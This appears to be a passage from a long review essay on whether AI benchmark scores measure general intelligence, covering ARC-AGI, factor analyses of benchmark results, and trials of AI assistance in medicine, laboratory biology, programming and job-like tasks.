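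Someone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence should count success on many different tasks as evidence of it, however the environments are weighted and however much training the success took. Benchmark scores are then relevant but one-sided evidence, because short exam-style questions are a small part of the environments in which an agent might pursue goals.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks the amount of training matters a great deal. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, on tasks it wasn't prepared for. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess after fifty games and another after fifty thousand, they play equally well, but the first learned far more efficiently.

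In a remark quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet calls intelligence a process and skill the output of that process. A developer can produce skill by adding training data, so on Chollet's view high scores show little until we know how much practice the model had on similar tasks. Outsiders usually don't know this. *On a measure of intelligence* expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

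In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, adapt human tests for each, and give each a tenth of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
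| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues would count high scores on every ability in this table as good evidence of general intelligence. Reasoning benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, so a model could lead on nineteen of them and still match GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires parity on every ability, so a high average can't make up for a gap. It also criticizes the definition for not specifying whether performing well when prompted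 is enough. The scores are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

Like Freiesleben's proposed network, the ten abilities come from research on people. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that applying a whole theory of human abilities to language models inevitably distorts it. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have. That is a reason to start from human abilities, but it doesn't show that a machine would need all ten.

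Dhar and colleagues would stop asking about intelligence and measure generality. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a spread of tasks:

*E*(*M*) = the average of *f*(*M*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*M*, *t*) is model *M*'s performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the frequency of each kind of task. The definition involves no hidden trait that explains the scores. Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who builds a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer can train and test the robot on all three sports without assuming it has "athletic intelligence".

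On this definition, benchmark scores are direct evidence of generality if the benchmarks are a fair sample of *Q*. But how general a model is depends on the choice of *Q*. Today's leading models are very general if *Q* consists of exam questions, but may not be if it consists of a month's work in an office.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average leaves out a lot, so they also measure how widely a model's successes spread over easy and hard tasks, and count a narrower spread as more general. Used alone, this measure can rank a weaker model as more general than a stronger one, because a model that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a narrower spread than a model whose limit is twice as high.

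### ARC-AGI, a test of learning

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that apply Chollet's definition. In the 2019 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule and relies only on very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task.

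Simple recall didn't get models far on these puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and solved about 20% of the private tasks. Language models did poorly until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, which required open-source entries, the best team solved 24%. Leading commercial models have since made so much progress on both versions that the foundation says the tests signalled the arrival of AI reasoning.

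The foundation also believes that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is how ARC-AGI numbers its colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. The model had evidently been trained on ARC-AGI material. This doesn't show how much it had practised, but on Chollet's definition any gain from such practice is skill rather than intelligence.

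ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, and even what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

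(*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above the human level

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and a model that doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more. To discourage practice, the foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This is a much weaker claim than that a typical person would finish them all. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* makes a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-2, where people solved only 66% of the tasks they attempted and could skip any that looked hard. It also argues that the grid puzzles favour solvers who see as humans do, and that the reasoning they test is mostly spatial.

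When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got about 95% on GPQA Diamond, scored 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Models that led on many benchmarks could barely begin to play unfamiliar games, which is a good reason not to infer general ability from a table of high scores.

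The set-up explains part of the failure, though. With a scaffold built by Duke University researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which carries only the model's own notes from one turn to the next. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's tools for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long histories. With these tools and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had wrongly expected people to keep their lead in learning from few actions.

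Its members have given different accounts of what success would mean. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and presents the series as a measure of the remaining gap. ARC Prize (2026) wrote at launch that the games test whether AI can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize later called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of AGI. It noted that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof.

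This caution is reasonable under Chollet's own definition. The number of actions measures how much experience Astra needed within a game, not how much it had beforehand. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games. Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

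Even so, the private games were new to Astra, and it worked out their rules and goals without instructions. That is better evidence that it can learn than any score on a science quiz.

### How a table of scores yields a general factor

Some researchers look for general intelligence in the pattern of scores across many models and tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He attributed this to a single general factor, *g*.

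To look for such a factor in AI, one starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The next step is to rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, and to calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. One then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share of the total variance is

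(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If twelve benchmarks are unrelated, the share is 1/12, or about 8%. It rises to 54% if the benchmarks correlate at 0.5, and to 75% if they correlate at 0.73.

Factor analysis, a related method, also allows for a part of each score that belongs to one benchmark alone:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, *g*ᵢ is the model's level on the general factor, *λ*ⱼ is the benchmark's loading (how closely its scores follow the factor), and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If two benchmarks are related only through the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

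A strong general factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, only a summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how the summary could exist without the capacity. Suppose that models have a hundred unrelated skills, and that each benchmark draws equally on seventy of them, picked at random. Two benchmarks will have about 49 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. The benchmark scores will show a strong general factor even though none of the hundred skills is general.

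The factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. If every model scored 30 points lower on every benchmark, the correlations and the factor would stay the same. A set of very weak models could have a strong general factor, so a strong factor doesn't show that the best model is near human level.

### General factors among language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for a general factor in public test results. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations among the twelve tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In tests of people, correlations are typically 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

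The comparison doesn't show that ability is more general in models than in people. Nine of the twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which are standard parts of human intelligence tests. Many of the tests were also much longer than a person could sit through, and longer tests have less random error, which raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

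They had expected four narrower factors besides the general one, including one for reasoning, but found only one narrower factor, which combined specialist knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor is intelligence or achievement, meaning skills the models learned in training. Chollet's distinction leads to the same question, which researchers can't answer from correlations between test scores.

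Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language puzzles. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64, and a standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance (the variance that the extracted factors explain together). Models with more parameters tended to score higher on that factor (*R*² = 0.474). After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

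Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences several capabilities and each capability influences scores along an S-shaped curve. This model produced three substantial factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. They roughly covered simple counting and parsing, tasks that need some understanding of meaning, and problems with many steps to track. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

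His own results don't fully support this conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor seems to have broken up mainly because he changed the curve, not because he adjusted for size. The average correlation after the adjustment, 0.48, is also about as high as the correlations found among people.

Adjusting benchmark scores for model size may remove part of the general ability we want to measure. If larger models are better at almost everything, size may be how developers produce that ability. Size would be a misleading influence only if it raised scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

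Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have built models for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. With only four models, even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance, and usually more. Krakauer accepts that the data are too few to confirm the change.

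### Zhu's two tests

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful analysis of current models. Zhu chose twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of 6 July 2026. Four were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, such as GDPval and a test of work at a computer's command line. He tested whether these four measure anything beyond a general ability to do well on tests. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported which hypotheses failed.

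His main results come from 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once.

The structural test is used to determine how many factors the scores contain and whether the economic benchmarks have their own. Zhu compared the variance of each factor with what a table of random numbers of the same shape would produce. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The first factor had 9.53 units, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule there is only one factor.

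Zhu extracted three factors to see how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in the models' scores on this factor (*R*² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of every benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

That 14.9-point drop just missed the 15-point threshold he had set. Its 95% interval ran from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the data are compatible with no change. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date is clearly associated with the general factor, but it's uncertain how much of the factor would remain after adjusting for it. The adjustment also removes real progress, since developers release new models partly because they have found ways to make them better.

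After the adjustment, Zhu's rule still gave only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test. They grouped together when he forced the analysis to produce three factors, but he treats this result as exploratory because no rule supported extracting that many.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. He did this once with a plain average of the eleven and once with three factors, recalculated each time without the hidden scores. If only a single general ability mattered, the average might be expected to predict as well as the factors. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77.1% of the variation and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval (1.9 to 5.5 points) excludes zero.

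Both results can be true, because a small second influence on the scores may be too weak to qualify as a factor among 96 configurations and still improve predictions slightly. Zhu recommends both tests for any new benchmark. Such a benchmark measures something new if it passes both, and mostly measures general progress again if it passes neither.

The factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. The other three economic benchmarks were also among the predictors each time. Linear methods, which fitted best, gave better predictions with the factors, but methods that use decision trees gave better predictions with the average. The gain may even come just from how the benchmarks are weighted. A plain average gives every benchmark equal weight, whereas the factors let the prediction rely more on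 the informative ones, which could help a little even if there were only one ability.

### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own collection, where one component accounted for about half of the variance, and offers two explanations. The deep reading is that a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. The contingent reading is that models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on each one to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

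Both readings predict high correlations, a strong general factor, and new models that beat old ones on nearly every benchmark. They differ on tasks that no developer has worked on. If the deep reading is right, a model with high scores on nineteen benchmarks should also do well on a twentieth benchmark of a new kind, whereas if the contingent reading is right, it might do badly until somebody collects the right training data.

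Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent reading in its second component, which was statistically borderline. Models that scored high on this component were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

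Developers' spending on specialised training data supports the same conclusion. If improving one ability were enough, they probably wouldn't need to buy practice material for one industry after another. But Epoch AI notes that this practice might also improve performance on other tasks, in which case the spending would be consistent with the deep reading too.

Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether models' scores on it track the general component. But nobody outside the company knows what a model was trained on, so it is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual for it. Tests that leading models do badly on also get the most attention, which would make unusual abilities look more separate from the general component than they are.

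ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the benchmark Epoch AI had in mind, and its results can support either reading. In the spring of 2026, models that did very well on other benchmarks scored less than 1% on it, as expected under the contingent reading. GPT-6 Astra's success fits the deep reading if OpenAI did nothing to prepare it for such games, and the contingent reading if OpenAI did a great deal, but the score alone doesn't show which is true.

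A training experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train copies of one model on a single skill each, then test every copy on the full range of tasks. If training on programming also raised scores in chemistry, law and unfamiliar games, that would support the view that a general ability underlies the scores. Singh and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment. Training on arena data doubled a small model's win rate on chat prompts but didn't raise its MMLU score. One small model and one comparison test can't decide the question. Developers could run the experiment at full scale, but they have little reason to publish the results.

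The truth may well lie between the two readings, because some abilities, such as reading a long prompt carefully, help with almost any task, while others, such as knowing how proteins fold, help with few. The stronger the evidence for the deep reading, the more someone choosing a model can infer from high scores about a task that no benchmark covers.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the major open problems in mathematics, which is evidence of ability that doesn't depend on a benchmark. As with the unsolved problems that Epoch AI collects, the systems can't have copied the answers from their training data. The problems had defeated specialists for decades and were much harder than anything on an exam. The proofs are very hard to reconcile with the view that language models only retrieve what they have read.

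Mathematical achievement doesn't by itself show how broad an AI system's abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues already gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so proving a famous conjecture wouldn't raise its total score. Dhar and colleagues, and Legg and Hutter, also treat mathematics as one area among many. Chollet would ask how much mathematical training came before the proof, although solving an open problem guarantees that at least part of the work was new.

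On the contingent reading, we would also expect AI systems to succeed most in mathematics. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and gets exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics has a large literature, and a computer can check a formal proof. A system might therefore become superhuman at proving theorems without improving at work where nobody can say exactly what counts as success. Epoch AI gives the older example of AlphaGo, which played go better than any person and could do nothing else.

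If the same system also did well in fields that have little in common with mathematics, the combination would be better evidence of breadth than the proofs alone. GPT-6 Astra has a mixed record across fields. It did very well on GPQA Diamond and learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the people who finished them, but it rarely chose the right next experiment on LabBench.

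## Whether benchmark scores predict results in real work

A bank that gives job applicants an arithmetic test can check a year later whether the people with high scores made fewer mistakes at work. If they did, the test has criterion validity, which means its scores predicted an outcome outside the test.

The outcome of using an AI system in real work might be how many patients seek the right kind of care or how many hours a programmer needs to fix a bug. Researchers have to measure such outcomes directly, because a second benchmark may have the same peculiarities as the first.

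Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the AI. For example, *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) recounts that Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned in mid-2025 to give the work of 45 customer-service staff to an AI voice bot, but dropped the plan the next month after the staff union said that calls were increasing. Calls might have increased even without the bot. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning the AI at random, so that the groups with and without it are otherwise alike on average.

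Trials usually involve only a few models, so they can show that people got little out of a model with a high score, but not whether models with higher scores help people more. To find that out, researchers would have to measure the outcome for many models, and few have done so.

A model can do well on a test but help people little in practice for three common reasons. The test may have missed a skill the work requires. People may have used the system badly, for example by leaving out important facts. Or the workplace may have limited the gain, as when programmers write code faster but their colleagues take just as long to review it. A better benchmark would help only with the first problem.

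### People asking chatbots for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

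The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search. When the models were given the full scenarios without a human user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

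Conversation records show where the models' advantage was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full scenarios. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the ones users chose were correct only slightly more often.

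The scoring may explain some of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to be counted as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

These results mainly suggest that people used the systems badly, though the users may not have been at fault. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask them questions. A medical exam question supplies the facts, so it doesn't test whether a model can get them from a patient. The models also made mistakes. When two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

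Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores predicted how well users did. They tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases users succeeded less than 20% of the time on a topic where the model scored above 80%. Scores and user results were largely uncorrelated across the 30 combinations of model and scenario. This is good evidence that a model's exam score on a topic doesn't predict how well people will handle that topic with its help. The study included only three models, which is too few to show whether people generally do better with higher-scoring models.

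Replacing the human users with a language model playing a patient did not predict human results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their success at this in each scenario had no clear relationship to people's success. For choosing an action, the relationship was weak.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, although higher exam scores wouldn't show this. The participants imagined an illness from a written description, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms differently.

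Users with more training can benefit a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis and none of the others did. The students probably knew better than the public which facts to give the model and which suggestions to believe, but the two trials also used different cases. Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI, and doctors diagnosed cases only marginally better with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

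### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that generation could help beginners do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks, such as growing cells, in 39 four-hour sessions. The study randomly assigned them to have either the internet alone or the internet plus access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

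The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference, but with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Given a 6.6% completion rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

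Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on most of the individual steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably gives a modest benefit rather than a very large one.

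The trial supports two explanations for the gap between these results and the benchmark scores. First, written benchmark questions don't test manual skills or the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Second, the models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for specific DNA sequences and materials, and beginners have trouble noticing such errors.

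Some participants may also have used the AI badly. Two in five never sent a model a photograph, for instance. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. That is only weak evidence against the idea that participants just needed to use AI more, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

AI helped beginners much more with written problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across several benchmarks. Beginners can therefore get useful answers from a model, which makes it more plausible that missing laboratory skills explain the weak result in the laboratory. However, the two studies had different participants and tasks, and AI made no clear difference on one written benchmark.

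### Code that passes tests but not review

On SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix counts as correct if it passes the automated tests. In an open-source project, a fix also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

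The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted in the past, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results for inconsistency between reviews:

adjusted acceptance rate = maintainers' acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

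Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The second group supports the explanation that the benchmark missed a needed skill, since automated tests check what code does and not whether other people can easily maintain it. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises the code after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

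Automated tests can also be too strict, partly because programmers write them to check one particular change, as OpenAI points out. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 problems, and they found an acceptable solution to only one of the problems. In this sample, the tests were too lenient much more often than too strict. But the sample comes from three projects, and the faults OpenAI found may be more common in others.

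It is unclear whether the gap between benchmark scores and adjusted acceptance rates was growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Experienced programmers at work

In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR ran a trial to find out whether AI saved programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. They completed 246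 tasks, which took about two hours each. When the programmers were allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the change in working time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The 19% estimate adjusts for how difficult they had expected each task to be. The unadjusted difference was larger, at 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

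Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five of them contributed, though the trial was too small to test each one separately. Their findings give some support to all three explanations. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and said it lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about their projects. A benchmark of self-contained problems doesn't test for this knowledge. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

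The programmers could ignore the AI whenever they liked, so the slowdown suggests that they often used it when it wasn't saving them time. Overconfidence would explain this, since they still believed after the trial that it had made them faster. Some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it took less effort. People who know a large project well also need less help, which limited the gain. The AI slowed the programmers down more on tasks they knew better.

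Newer tools probably save more time. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning programmers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing from the trial. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer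 productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analysis of the data, gives speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Even when AI saves an individual programmer time, the team may gain less. Suppose that writing code accounts for 40% of the work needed to deliver a change, and that planning, review and everything else account for 60%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls to

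0.4/10 + 0.6 = 0.64

so the work takes 36% less time. Even instant code couldn't reduce the total by more than 40%, however well the model did on a programming benchmark. If review then took longer because there was more code to read, the saving would be smaller still.

Some evidence suggests that the workplace can limit the benefit of AI programming tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual programmers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per programmer and failures per change had grown several times faster than their output. Some of the extra bugs, however, point to faults in the AI's code. The data don't come from a randomised trial, so other changes at these companies may also have contributed to these results.

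### Benchmarks built to resemble paid work

Some researchers have responded to these gaps by building benchmarks from real jobs. *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces one such benchmark and describes two of the best-known earlier ones. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts compare a model's finished work with a person's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and its main result is the automation rate, the share that an agent completes to an acceptable standard. The best agent had a rate of 2.5% in the early results, which are too old to show much about today's agents.

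*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of work. Its 1,490 tasks come from more than 250 experts, who contributed projects they had already done in their jobs. An agent gets a computer with the necessary software and must produce a finished file, such as a financial model or a design for a manufactured part. A program then checks the result against the expert's own version or a list of requirements.

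News coverage in July 2026 focused on the low scores. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that models scored below 25%, while PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) put the best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, at 26.2%. That system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an older test of command-line work, but less than 10% on the hardest group of Berkeley tasks. The gap suggests that Terminal-Bench missed skills such as working with specialist software for hours without a serious mistake. Strict marking also lowered the Berkeley scores, because a task failed if any part of the result was missing or wrong.

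Scores have since risen quickly. On the first version's public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2%, according to the archived results in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. The company helped to fund the benchmark. On a revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists these results in November 2026:

| Model | Tasks fully completed (%) | Score with partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
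| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9 | 77.4 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 | 73.1 |

Only four tasks separate first place from fourth. The standard error for the top result is about 4.5 percentage points, so this table can't show which of the four is best. Scores with partial credit are about 30 points higher, which shows that the agents usually get much of a task right. How useful partly correct work is depends on the job. An editor can easily fix most mistakes in a storyboard, but an error in a set of accounts may take longer to find than the accounts took to prepare.

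These benchmarks test more of the skills that work requires than a science quiz does, but they don't measure how well people would use the agents or how much a workplace would gain from them. They also leave out parts of the work. Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose results they can check, so they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game. In a real job, someone has to decide what kind of game to make, and that may be the hardest part. Expert graders judged 89% of the tasks in GDPval's 220-task public set to be well specified. That is good for a test, but a manager's requests may not be as clear.

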